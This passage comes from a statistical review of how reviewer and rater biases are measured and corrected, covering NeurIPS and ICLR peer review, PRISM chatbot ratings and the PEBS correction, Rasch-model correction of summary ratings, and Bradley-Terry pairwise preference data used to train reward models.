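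Cortes and Lawrence say the observed correlation fits their model, which they take to predict 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27) = 0.502. But that ratio is the expected correlation between two single reviews, and the experiment compared committee means, in which individual opinions partly average out. For means of three reviews, the fitted variances predict a correlation of 0.75, about three standard errors above the observed value, so the committees agreed much less than the model implies.

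Arbuzov and colleagues calculated that, for two means of three reviews each to correlate at 0.55, the noise variance must be 2.45 times the variance of quality. The ratio in the fitted model is about 1. Their ratio also fits the committees' decisions better. In their simulation, a second committee accepts 50.5 per cent of the papers that the first accepted, compared with 50 per cent in the 2014 experiment and 49 per cent in the 2021 repeat. Cortes and Lawrence's simulation gave a little over 60 per cent, though with so few accepted papers they could not rule out sampling error.

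The mismatch may have arisen because reviewers of the same paper discussed it before their scores were final. Agreement produced by one committee's discussion would increase the model's estimate of the variance due to shared quality, but the other committee would not share that agreement. Whatever the cause, correcting offsets still helps little. If the variance of the corrected scores stays the same but is divided in the ratio that Arbuzov and colleagues found, perfect correction raises the share due to shared quality from 0.52 to 0.55, again a gain of three percentage points.

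Differences in severity account for less than half of the disagreement between reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers weigh rigour, originality, clarity and significance differently. They propose collecting a separate score for each and combining the scores with weights agreed by the program committee. However, they don't want to eliminate individual opinion. Two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly, and when reviewers make different errors, they don't always exclude the same kind of paper.

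The corrected scores were also weak predictors of later influence. Their correlation with the logarithm of the citation count seven years later was 0.05 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected papers. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and correlations tend to be lower among accepted papers because their scores cover a narrower range.

### A weakly linked group of reviewers

The calculations above assume that papers go to reviewers at random, but conferences match papers to reviewers by expertise and reviewers' preferences, so specialists mostly review papers in their own field. Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, examined the effect by drawing a graph in which a line joins two reviewers who scored the same paper. They searched for groups of reviewers that had few lines to the rest of the graph relative to their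 size.

About 4 per cent of the reviewers in the 2015 assignments formed such a group. Most of the group worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Of the 78 reviewers who gave reinforcement learning as their main subject, 50 were in the group. The 2016 assignments had no comparable group.

A correction based on only a few shared papers is unreliable. If ten papers each have one reviewer from the group and one from outside it, the 2014 variances imply that the gap between the two scores for one paper has a variance of 2 × (0.24 + 1.27) = 3.02. The average of ten such gaps has a standard deviation of 0.55 points, so the group could easily look half a point too severe by chance.

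Shrinkage prevents a large false correction here, but it can also hide a real difference. In the extreme case, a group has no links to the others, as many papers as reviewers, and four scores per reviewer. If its scores were one point lower than everyone else's, the 2014 model would attribute only about 0.13 of that point to the reviewers. The rest would count as lower quality or less favourable opinions, because the model assumes that offsets vary little and that each reviewer's offset is independent of the others'. Offsets are not independent when a whole research community shares a standard. Shah and colleagues recommend that chairs check the graph before sending out the papers, while they can still add links.

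### Keeping only the rankings

A more drastic remedy is to discard the scores and keep only each reviewer's ranking of the papers they reviewed. A reviewer who gives three papers 9, 8 and 3 then contributes the same information as one who gives them 6, 5 and 4. This removes differences in offset and slope, and any other distortion that preserves the order, without estimating anything.

Shah and colleagues found good reason to distrust the review scores at NIPS 2016. The conference used a five-point scale and told reviewers to reserve scores of 3 or more for the best 30 per cent of submissions, but nearly 60 per cent of the scores were 3 or more. The submissions may have been unusually good, or reviewers may have been generous. Either way, many authors had well-scored papers rejected. The organisers also asked reviewers to rank the papers they had scored, and 2,189 did so. The rankings did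 not affect decisions, but they could separate papers to which a reviewer had given the same score.

Rankings also discard useful information. A reviewer with four excellent papers must still rank one of them last, even if it is better than another reviewer's first choice. Like subtracting each reviewer's mean, ranking removes differences in the quality of reviewers' batches along with differences in their severity. A reviewer who reads only one paper adds no information because there is nothing to rank it against.

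Larger batches reduce this loss. Arbuzov and colleagues point to the ALMA observatory, where applicants for telescope time rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. Over five rounds and more than 8,000 proposals, the applicants' rankings varied about as much as panel members' independent scores had. This suggests that rankings can replace scores at that scale, but not that they are more consistent. ALMA also began hiding applicants' identities when it changed the system, so the two effects are hard to separate.

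### What scores can add to rankings

Wang and Shah prove that reviewers' scores can be more useful than rankings alone, even when nothing is known about how the reviewers distort them. Many researchers have assumed that only the rankings are usable in that situation. In Wang and Shah's simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two papers, and a coin toss decides who gets which. Each reviewer turns true quality into a score by a strictly increasing rule, so a better paper always gets a higher score from the same reviewer. The rule can otherwise take any form, even one chosen to mislead. Neither reviewer has compared the papers, so an analyst who relies on rankings can only guess which paper is better.

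Choosing the paper with the higher score is no better than guessing if one reviewer always scores higher than the other. The analyst would then always choose the lenient reviewer's paper, which is the better one half the time. Wang and Shah show that no fixed rule is better than guessing in every case. They instead let chance play a part, and choose the higher-scored paper with probability

(1 + w(gap)) / 2

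The gap is the difference between the two scores, and w is any function that rises with the gap and stays between 0 and 1, such as w(x) = x/(1 + x). If the scores are 0.6 and 0.3, the gap is 0.3, w is 0.3/1.3 = 0.231, and the analyst chooses the higher-scored paper with probability 0.615. This is not the probability that the choice is right.

To see why the method works, suppose a strict reviewer would give the better of two papers 0.3 and the worse one 0.1, while a lenient reviewer would give them 0.8 and 0.6.

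| Who scores the better paper | Better paper's score | Worse paper's score | Chance of choosing the better paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.385 |
| Lenient reviewer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.706 |

The coin toss makes the two assignments equally likely, so the analyst is right with probability (0.385 + 0.706)/2 = 0.545. The gap between the scores is wider when leniency favours the better paper, because the difference in quality then adds to the effect of leniency instead of partly cancelling it. The analyst follows the scores more often when the gap is wide, and therefore more often when the scores are right.

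The general proof has the same structure. Let f and g be the two reviewers' rules, and let the better paper have quality a and the worse one quality b. The better paper's lead is f(a) − g(b) under one assignment and g(a) − f(b) under the other. The sum of these leads is

[f(a) − f(b)] + [g(a) − g(b)]

Both brackets are positive because both rules are increasing, so if one of the two leads is negative, the other is positive and larger in magnitude. Random assignment is essential because it gives the helpful case the same weight as the misleading one. If the lenient reviewer always received the worse paper, the analyst in the example would be right only 38.5 per cent of the time.

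The guaranteed advantage over guessing is always positive but can be arbitrarily small. Suppose two papers differ in quality by 0.01, and one reviewer reports true quality while the other adds 1 to it. The analyst is then right 50.125 per cent of the time. If the second reviewer adds 10 instead, this falls to about 50.004 per cent.

Wang and Shah's method is less accurate than simply choosing the higher score when reviewers are well calibrated. In a simulation in which both reviewers reported true quality, choosing the higher score was always right, while their method was right only a little over 60 per cent of the time. When one reviewer added 1 to every score, their method was right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for choosing the higher score.

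Wang and Shah extend the result to rankings of many papers, where scores can help decide the order of neighbouring papers when the rankings don't settle it. The extension also depends on random assignment, which conferences don't use. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that scores contain nothing beyond the rankings, but it doesn't give chairs a practical reason to prefer scores.

### Least-squares calibration

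Tan and colleagues assume that a reviewer perceives a paper's quality with some error and then applies a rule that turns the perceived quality into a score. The analyst chooses an assumption about these rules that falls between the additive model and arbitrary distortion, for example that every reviewer's rule is a straight line or only that it increases. Least-squares calibration then searches for the qualities and rules that reproduce all the scores with the smallest sum of squared perception errors.

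If each reviewer's scoring rule is linear, two papers scored by both reviewers are enough to convert one reviewer's scores to the other's scale. Suppose reviewer A gives two papers 4 and 6, and reviewer B gives the same papers 5 and 9. If the scores contain no error, B's score is always twice A's score minus 3. If B then gives a third paper 7, A would have given it 5, so all three papers can be compared as if A had scored them.

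Tan and colleagues use this step to test the whole assignment of papers to reviewers. The analyst starts with each reviewer as a separate group and merges any two groups that have scored at least two of the same papers. The merged group covers all the papers of both, so it may share two papers with a third group that neither could have joined alone. If some group ends up covering every paper, the scores determine every paper's quality exactly, apart from the zero point and unit of the scale. Otherwise, exact recovery isn't guaranteed, and chairs can ask a reviewer in one group to score two papers from another.

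This condition assumes that reviewers make no errors of perception. In the simulation with errors, the method found twice as many of the best papers as plain averaging did, but the variance of the errors was about 17 per cent of the variance in quality. In the NeurIPS 2014 model, individual opinion had about as much variance as quality. The simulated reviewers also differed in slope, which gave the method more to correct. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much the method would help at a real conference.

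In the test on real homework, the method did slightly better than plain averaging, but the other three calibration methods did slightly worse. Two earlier methods fell short of averaging by 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and least-squares calibration that assumed only increasing rules fell short by 2.4 points. Tan and colleagues could not run a similar test on conference reviews because the public data don't show which reviews come from the same person.

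### The same score in different topics

Reviewers' standards may also differ between whole research communities. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2026 into topics by content, then compared acceptance rates for papers with nearly the same average score.

Among papers with an average score of about 5 in 2026, the median difference in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.18 percentage points. The difference between the topics at the 90th and 10th percentiles was 15.29 points. Over all six years combined, the chairs accepted 52.6 per cent of such papers in the five most favoured topics and 6.6 per cent in the five least favoured. That last comparison exaggerates the typical difference because it uses only the extremes of 55 topics and combines years with different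 standards.

Chance could also explain much of the median gap. If every topic had a true acceptance rate of 30 per cent and 75 papers near this score, two topics would typically differ by about 5 points, and topics at the 90th and 10th percentiles would differ by about 14. A model that predicts acceptance from score and year provides better evidence. Adding the paper's topic improved its predictions by more than chance would explain (p = 0.018 when the test allowed for papers that belong to several topics). Topic therefore seems to matter, but the size of its typical effect is uncertain.

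Different acceptance rates for papers with the same score don't show which topic's reviewers are stricter. If the chairs accept half of the papers with a score of 5 in one topic and 30 per cent in another, they may be allowing for stricter reviewers in the first topic, where a 5 indicates a better paper. Alternatively, reviewers in both topics may have the same standards while the chairs favour a fashionable subject. The chairs may also have learned something from the written reviews that the scores don't reflect.

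A conference that adjusted scores until acceptance rates matched would assume that the chairs' decisions were right. If the chairs had favoured one topic, the adjustment would build that preference into the scores. Xu and colleagues tested a few simple explanations, including the idea that reviewers in topics with a higher bar are stricter because they are more expert. Reviewers' stated confidence, an imperfect sign of expertise, had no clear relation to the bar.

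Xu and colleagues suggest linking the topics through anchor papers scored by reviewers from several topics, reviewers who work across topics, or a statistical adjustment after scoring. None of the three appears in ICLR's public record. Anchor papers would show whether one community scores the same work lower than another does. But if the communities value different things, the gap on a theoretical paper may not apply to an experimental one.

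In 2026, ICML adopted a more limited source of comparisons, which is authors' rankings of their own papers. Authors with several submissions rank them, and the organisers adjust the review scores to agree with that order. In an experiment at ICML 2023, this reduced the estimated error in the scores. The rankings can link topics only through authors who submit papers in more than one.

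## People rating chatbot answers on a numerical scale

A person who rates chatbot answers may give ten times as many scores as a conference reviewer but share no items with any other rater, because people often write their own questions and then score answers that nobody else has seen. An analyst has enough scores to estimate how generous each rater is, but needs something other than shared items to tell a strict rater from one who received poor answers.

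### The PRISM dataset

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe a public collection of such ratings. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial. The participant wrote an opening prompt, up to four of 21 models answered it, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn for the participant to rate. The dataset contains 68,371 scored answers, or about 45 per person.

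The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores. To capture differences of opinion, Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They chose a slider because it shows how strongly a person prefers one answer to another, but they acknowledge that such scores are harder to compare between people. They ranked the 21 models using only comparisons between scores from the same person, which removes offsets between people.

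Every score in PRISM has a pseudonymous identifier for the person who gave it. Many feedback datasets lack these identifiers, which are needed to estimate a rater's offset.

Raters can also differ in how much of a scale they use. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated the movements of simulated robots on scales they chose themselves. They used between six and seven levels on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 levels, so the same number could mean different things from different people. Analysts can check these ratings against the simulator's own calculation of how well each robot did, but chatbot answers have no such reference score.

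### Fitting a line for each rater

Raj's method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), uses a reward model in place of shared items. Raj first trained one reward model on pairs of answers from 1,113 PRISM participants, without data on who had rated which pair. On pairs from 278 other participants, the reward model correctly predicted which answer the participant preferred 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

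The next step relates each rater's scores to the reward model's output with a straight line:

score = slope × reward + offset + noise

An answer's reward is the same for every rater, but each rater has their own slope and offset. The offset is the average score the rater would give to answers with a reward of zero. Raj finds each rater's slope and offset by least squares.

Finally, PEBS shrinks each rater's slope and offset towards the group average, using the formula w = T / (T + V) from the first section. Raj estimates that the true offsets have a variance (T) of 115.7, or a standard deviation of 10.8 points, and that the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. If a rater seems 12 points too generous after six scores, V is about 23.5²/6 = 92 and w is 0.56, so PEBS applies an offset of 6.7 points. After 45 scores, V is about 12 and w is 0.90, so the offset is 10.8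 points. Slopes are harder to estimate. For the rater with the least certain slope, PEBS keeps only about a fifth of the estimated difference from the average.

Relative to the noise in one score, the PRISM raters' offsets are about as large as those at NeurIPS 2014. The ratio of offset variance to noise variance is 0.21 for PRISM and 0.19 for NeurIPS. The PRISM offsets are easier to correct mainly because the raters gave many more scores.

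The noise includes everything about an answer that the reward model misses, as well as people's inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person scored the same answer from the same model twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search covered only large gaps, so it doesn't show how common they are. No slope or offset could correct these gaps.

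A reward model is an imperfect substitute for shared items because it learns only from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Its scores show which answer to a prompt is better, but not whether the answers to one prompt are better on the whole than the answers to another. A person who asks about subjects that chatbots handle badly will therefore give low scores and seem strict. This is a problem for an analyst who wants to remove strictness from the scores and keep quality. It does not matter for predicting that person's future scores, because the person will probably ask similar questions again.

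### How much the predictions improve

Raj tested the method on the 1,394 participants with at least six usable scores. He divided each person's scores into five parts, fitted the person's line to four of them and predicted the fifth, repeating this until he had predicted every part. He compared these predictions with those from one common line for everyone. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical prediction error that gives extra weight to large errors.

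| Prediction method | Error (points) | Change from common line |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One common line | 25.52 | |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate line, shrunk towards the average | 23.33 | −8.58% |

The method reduces the error by 2.2 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the reduction comes from giving each rater a separate line, and shrinkage contributes the remaining 0.4 points.

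Correcting offsets could not have done much better. The squared error with the common line is 25.52² = 651, and differences in offset account for 115.7 of it, or 18 per cent. Even if the analyst knew every offset exactly, the error would be about 23.1 points. This remaining error comes from differences in slope, noise and aspects of people's preferences that the reward model doesn't capture.

Offsets also explain most of the gain Raj observed. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46 per cent, compared with 0.74 per cent for shrinking only the slopes. The benefit from offsets remained even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they no longer corresponded to the answers. Most of the improvement therefore comes from knowing roughly where on the slider a person tends to score, which doesn't require a reward model.

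The gain was smaller in harder tests. When Raj predicted the last fifth of each person's scores from the earlier ones, the error fell by 7.55 per cent. This suggests that people's scoring habits were fairly stable over the PRISM task, which took 70 minutes on average. When he predicted each conversation from the person's other conversations, the error fell by 5.88 per cent. In the original test, scores from one conversation could appear in both the data used for fitting and the data to predict, so some of what looked like a rater's offset was probably the effect of a conversation that had gone unusually well or badly.

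P-GenRM, which groups people with similar preferences and fits a line for each group, did better than PEBS on the same test, reducing the error by 8.13 per cent. It needs more computation for each prediction.

PEBS needs at least five scores from a rater to improve on the common line, and with around three it makes predictions worse. Without shrinkage, a separate line needs about 20 scores to match the common line. In theory, shrinkage can't make predictions worse on average if the model is right and the analyst knows the true values of T and V. The worse predictions at three scores therefore probably come from errors in estimating these variances, or from raters whose scores don't follow a straight line. Raj recommends using the common line until a rater has given five scores.

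Even with enough scores, the correction improved predictions for 1,002 participants but made them worse for 392, or 28.1 per cent. Raj is concerned about unusual raters who have given few scores, because shrinkage corrects them too little, and he recommends checking whether they belong to underrepresented groups. But pulling an unusual rater part of the way to the average is usually still better than using the common line, which ignores the difference altogether. The people whose predictions become worse are more likely to be those already close to the average, for whom the correction is mainly noise.

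Raj also checked whether corrections for demographic groups could replace corrections for each rater, and found them a poor substitute. Of six characteristics, including age, region and education, only gender had a statistically significant relation to the offset, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variance.

The method worked about as well on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, reducing the error by 9.66 per cent. The dataset has 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts, or one per person per prompt, so the raters are all linked by the prompts they share and the result doesn't depend on a reward model to connect them. But correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse.

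### Why the order of the answers stays the same

If the common line is 60 + 10 × reward and one rater's line is 75 + 5 × reward, that rater is more generous than average but distinguishes less between answers.

| | Reward of 1 | Reward of 0 | Reward of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score predicted by the common line | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Score predicted by the rater's line | 80 | 75 | 70 |

The predicted scores differ, but the order is the same. A line with a positive slope always gives a higher score to the answer with the higher reward, whatever its offset. The order could change only if the slope were negative, meaning that the rater tends to prefer answers with lower rewards. After shrinkage, only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope, and it was close to zero.

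PEBS therefore can't detect that someone prefers an answer that the reward model ranks second. Raj confirmed that the corrected and uncorrected rewards were each higher for the preferred answer in 68.34 per cent of the pairs tested. Benchmarks that only test whether a reward model picks the best answer can't show any benefit from PEBS.

The correction can still change how confident a prediction is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a wider gap between two rewards means a more certain choice, and a rater's slope widens or narrows that gap. Raj reports that a standard measure of the error in the predicted probabilities fell by 5.7 per cent on average. The median change was close to zero, so a minority of cases produced the gain. Raj attributes the gain to people with unusual offsets. This is puzzling, because a person's offset cancels when the same person compares two answers, so only the slope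 should matter.

### Whether the reward used for training improves

Predicting each person's scores more accurately is different from producing a better reward for training one model for everyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, asks whether developers should aim for an average of people's preferences, a separate reward for each person or group, or a compromise that holds up across groups. PEBS directly serves the second aim because it predicts the score a particular person would give.

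The method changes very little if the aim is an average score. Suppose there are only two raters, with predicted scores of 60 + 10 × reward and 75 + 5 × reward. The average prediction is 67.5 + 7.5 × reward. Because its slope is positive, it ranks all answers exactly as the original reward model did, and only the scale is different. The same is true for any number of raters whose average slope is positive.

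Rescaling all the rewards can affect training, but developers can get the same effect without knowing anything about the raters. In RLHF, they usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Doubling all the rewards shifts the balance between reward and penalty as halving the penalty would.

Raj trained his reward model on comparisons between two answers rated by the same person, so each rater's offset cancelled out. Removing offsets, which accounted for most of the correction's gain in prediction, therefore had no effect on the reward model. Removing them before training could improve a pooled reward if the model were trained on the scores themselves.

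Raj offers two pieces of evidence that the correction still helps in training. First, he trained a language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using a different reward model from the one described above. Training with the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved a certain distance from its starting point, but training with the corrected reward did not. A judge's scores were 2.16 higher for the corrected version, and the confidence interval excluded zero.

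This result is hard to interpret because Raj does not say in the paper or its appendices which rater's line he used to calculate the corrected reward, how many runs he compared or what scale the judge used. If he used the line of the person who wrote each prompt, the offset added the same amount to every possible answer to that prompt, so in principle it should not affect which answers the model learns to prefer. The slopes would have given more weight to some people's prompts than to others'. A change in the overall scale of the rewards might also have made training more stable. To separate these explanations, Raj would have to compare PEBS with a simple rescaling of the original rewards.

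In the second test, Raj used the corrected reward to relabel pairs of answers, then trained new language models on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair without a separate reward model. He then tested whether the models could identify which answers people preferred when the models had not seen those people's data. Accuracy rose by 8.81 percentage points for Llama-3-8B, in a single training run, and by 12.90 points for Mistral-7B, averaged over seven runs.

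These gains are large and concern new people, so they are more relevant to a pooled reward than the reduction in prediction error. But they may have little to do with correcting raters. The appendices add no detail about the relabelling procedure, but if it means choosing the answer with the higher corrected reward, the uncorrected reward would have given the same labels, because a correction with a positive slope doesn't change the order of the answers. The improvement could then come from replacing people's inconsistent choices with the reward model's more consistent ones. Relabelling the pairs with the uncorrected reward would test this, but Raj reports no such comparison. The evidence that PEBS improves a pooled reward is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it predicts individual scores.

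### Where the correction fails

The worst failures occurred in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people scored answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The dataset doesn't identify the people, so Raj treated the five qualities as five raters. He trained reward models, starting from four language models, on the scores for either coherence or verbosity and measured how much PEBS reduced the error in predicting coherence.

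| Starting model | Reward model trained on coherence | Reward model trained on verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | +42.15% | +43.18% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | +19.99% | +41.83% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −109.76% | +43.05% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171.16% | +42.53% |

A figure of −171 per cent means the error was 2.7 times as large as with the common line. The gain for Mistral-Small-22B was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Training on verbosity avoided the failures for coherence, but predictions of verbosity became 33 to 84 per cent worse for all four starting models.

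The two reward models that failed on coherence gave nearly the same reward to every answer. When rewards vary so little, the scores hardly determine the slope, and a small error in the rewards can have a large effect on the prediction. Raj treats this as a possible warning sign and doesn't claim to have found the cause. The failures don't show that PEBS would harm predictions for real people, because coherence and verbosity are different qualities, not two opinions of the same one. PEBS reduced the error on ratings from identifiable people, in PRISM and PluriHarms, with all three reward models Raj tried.

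Raj also proposes using a small pilot study to forecast how much the correction would reduce error, so that developers can decide whether it is worth making. The shrinkage formula implies that correcting offsets reduces the expected squared error by T × w. Raj adds a similar term for the slope and averages over the raters.

The forecast gains were very close to those Raj observed for PRISM (8.43 per cent forecast, 8.58 observed) and PluriHarms (8.81 forecast, 8.64 observed). The forecast also matched the results from two other datasets, but one of them groups scores by online forum instead of by person. In the other, OASST2, the observed gain depended heavily on the test. It was 8.33 per cent in the version used to check the forecast, but only 1.21 per cent in another version that selected data differently and replaced the reward with a different quantity.

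The formula predicted a gain of 17.96 per cent for MultiPref, but the actual gain was 0.47 per cent. Annotators in this dataset compare answers on a five-point scale that also expresses how confident they are. Raj explains that the method assumes normally distributed differences and noise, which a short scale of ordered categories doesn't provide. He suggests other distributions that might work better but doesn't test them.

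PEBS is single-author work presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, and nobody else appears to have published a replication or detailed criticism of it. Raj has released his code and fitted values, and PRISM is public, so other researchers could check the main result fairly easily. The size of that result is plausible given how much people's offsets vary. The claims about training need new experiments more than replication.

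### Correcting ratings of summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply the examiners' approach to an older set of AI ratings. They point out that testing companies train large groups of raters to follow a marking guide, and that some research finds few large differences in how severely raters within these groups mark. AI developers often hire smaller groups for temporary projects, so one unusual rater can have more influence.

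The data come from OpenAI's research on training language models to summarise text. Fifteen raters scored summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, on scales from 1 to 7. The 19 sources of summaries were 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a rule that copied the first three sentences of the article. The dataset contains 6,312 ratings.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the many-facet Rasch model from the section on clinical examinations, but gave each rater separate thresholds between the seven marks so that the model could capture a rater's avoidance of the ends of the scale as well as severity. They found three raters who were usually lenient and three who were usually severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also gave marks unusually close to the middle of the scale.

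The correction changed the ranking of the sources. T5 had the highest raw average among the language models, followed by a model trained on the news articles' own summaries and then a model trained with human feedback. After correction, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages could lead developers to choose the wrong system.

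Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish compare only the rankings, because the raw averages are in points and the corrected ones are in logits. It is therefore unknown how far the correction moved the quality estimates. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish have no independent measure of quality to show that the new ranking is better, and they describe the work as a proof of concept.

There is reason to doubt that severity caused the change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a severe rater would have lowered every source's scores by a similar amount, which should have had little effect on the ranking. Rater 10's habit of giving middling scores would have brought the sources' scores closer together but would not by itself have reversed their order.

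The change might instead come from Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitting the model separately for each of the 19 sources. They did this because the data couldn't determine the estimates of a joint model that included source as a variable. Each separate fit has its own undetermined constant, like a group of raters with no links to the others, so comparisons between sources depend partly on how the analyst sets these constants. A joint model with enough shared items would avoid this problem. Predicting held-back scores, as Raj did, would show whether the correction had made the estimates more accurate.

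Using the estimates to find raters who need attention is less risky than using them to correct scores, because a mistaken correction can change which system a developer chooses. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5 per cent of raters on each measure and giving them feedback or more training, which wastes some of a rater's time if the flag is mistaken.

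## Pairwise choices used to train reward models

Numerical ratings like those in PRISM are unusual in RLHF. More often, one person chooses the better of two answers, and developers look for the reward scores that make these choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains.

The first section mentioned that a rater's offset cancels in comparisons. To see why, suppose two answers deserve scores of r₁ and r₂, and a rater with an offset of b perceives them as r₁ + b and r₂ + b. The chance that this rater prefers the first answer is

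1 / (1 + exp(−[(r₁ + b) − (r₂ + b)]))
= 1 / (1 + exp(−[r₁ − r₂]))

Pairwise choices remove a rater's severity as completely as keeping only reviewers' rankings does. There is no offset to estimate or subtract, even if severity changes from day to day, as long as it is the same for both answers in a pair.

Other differences between raters remain. If rater k has a slope of s and gives an extra weight of w to some feature f, such as length, the log-odds that this rater prefers the first answer are

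s(r₁ − r₂) + w(f₁ − f₂)

Raters may also disagree about what makes an answer good, in which case no single r describes them all.

### What happens when slopes differ

A rater with a higher slope chooses the better answer more reliably. If one rater has a slope of 3 and another has a slope of 0.5, then when the true gap between two answers is 1, the first chooses the better answer with probability 0.953 and the second with probability 0.622. If each rater makes half of the choices for every pair, the pooled rate is 0.788, which implies a gap of 1.31 under the Bradley-Terry model. Averaging the two slopes would instead give a gap of 1.75.

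| True gap | Rater with slope 3 | Rater with slope 0.5 | Pooled rate | Implied gap | Implied gap / true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.646 | 0.525 | 0.585 | 0.34 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.622 | 0.788 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.731 | 0.864 | 1.85 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.940 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

Pooling averages the probabilities, and a probability can't rise above 1. Once the first rater is almost always right, a larger reward gap barely changes that rater's choices, and the pooled rate depends mainly on the second rater's mistakes. The pooled data therefore stretch small gaps and compress large ones, and dividing all the rewards by a constant would not correct this. The pooled data are also inconsistent. If three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the gaps inferred from the two neighbouring pairs add up to 2.62, but direct comparisons of the first and last answers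 imply a gap of 1.85.

The order of each pair is still right in this example, because both raters usually choose the better answer. The order can be wrong if the raters label different pairs. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The rater with slope 3 compares A with B many times, and the rater with slope 0.5 compares A with C. B then scores 3 points above A based on the first rater's choices, while C scores only 0.5 × 2 = 1 point above A based on the second rater's. The pooled scores rank B above C, although C is the best answer.

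### Preferences for features and opposed values

A rater's preference for long answers cancels out only when both answers are equally long. Suppose the shorter answer is better by 1 point, but this rater adds 1.5 points to the longer one for its extra length. The rater then chooses the shorter answer only 38 per cent of the time.

An analyst who knows which rater made each choice can estimate which raters favor length more than others do. But if all slopes are 1, adding 0.5 to every rater's weight for length and subtracting 0.5 × length from every answer's quality leaves all the predictions unchanged. Comparing raters therefore can't reveal whether they all value length too much.

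Raters with opposed values pose a different problem, because pooling their choices can make clear preferences look weak. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes a model in which each annotator has a separate reward function and each pair goes to an annotator chosen at random. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer a brief answer to a detailed one by 2 points and the rest prefer the detailed one by 2 points, the brief answer wins 57.6 per cent of the comparisons. That implies a gap of only 0.31 points.

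Pooling can also favour the answer with the lower average reward. If the minority prefers the detailed answer by 4 points instead of 2, that answer is ahead by 0.4 points on average, but the brief one still wins 53.6 per cent of the comparisons. This average assumes that a gap of a given size means the same for everyone. In the Bradley-Terry model, a wide gap reflects consistent choices, which may come from strong feelings or from careful reading.

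Many datasets contain too little information to separate these groups. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that developers can't sort users into groups and estimate a reward for each when they don't know who made each choice and a user may have made only one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the distribution of preferences among differing annotators requires rankings of at least three answers, not just pairwise choices. For example, if half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50 to 50, as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would reveal the difference, because only two of the six possible orders would appear.

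### Estimating how reliable each rater is

If the dataset records who made each choice, an analyst can estimate a slope for every rater along with the rewards. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) let the slope range from −1 to 1. An ideal rater has a slope of 1, a rater who chooses at random has a slope of 0, and one who systematically prefers the worse answer has a slope of −1. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a similar model in which the slope ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects a rater's commitment to the task.

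An older model, Crowd-BT, instead assumes each rater reverses the intended choice with a fixed probability. The two models differ most on easy pairs. A rater with a slope of 0.5 is right 62 per cent of the time when the gap is 1 and 88 per cent when it is 4. A Crowd-BT rater who is equally accurate at a gap of 1 is right only 76 per cent of the time at a gap of 4, because the rater reverses choices just as often when the answer is obvious.

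In both models, the analyst needs a way to tell a reliable rater from one who received easy pairs. In the slope model, the choices depend only on the slope multiplied by the gap, so a rater who chooses the better answer 95.3 per cent of the time may have a slope of 3 on a pair with a gap of 1, or a slope of 1 on a pair with a gap of 3. A second rater who judges the same pair resolves part of the ambiguity. If that rater is right 62.2 per cent of the time, the first rater's slope must be six times the second's, whatever the gap is.

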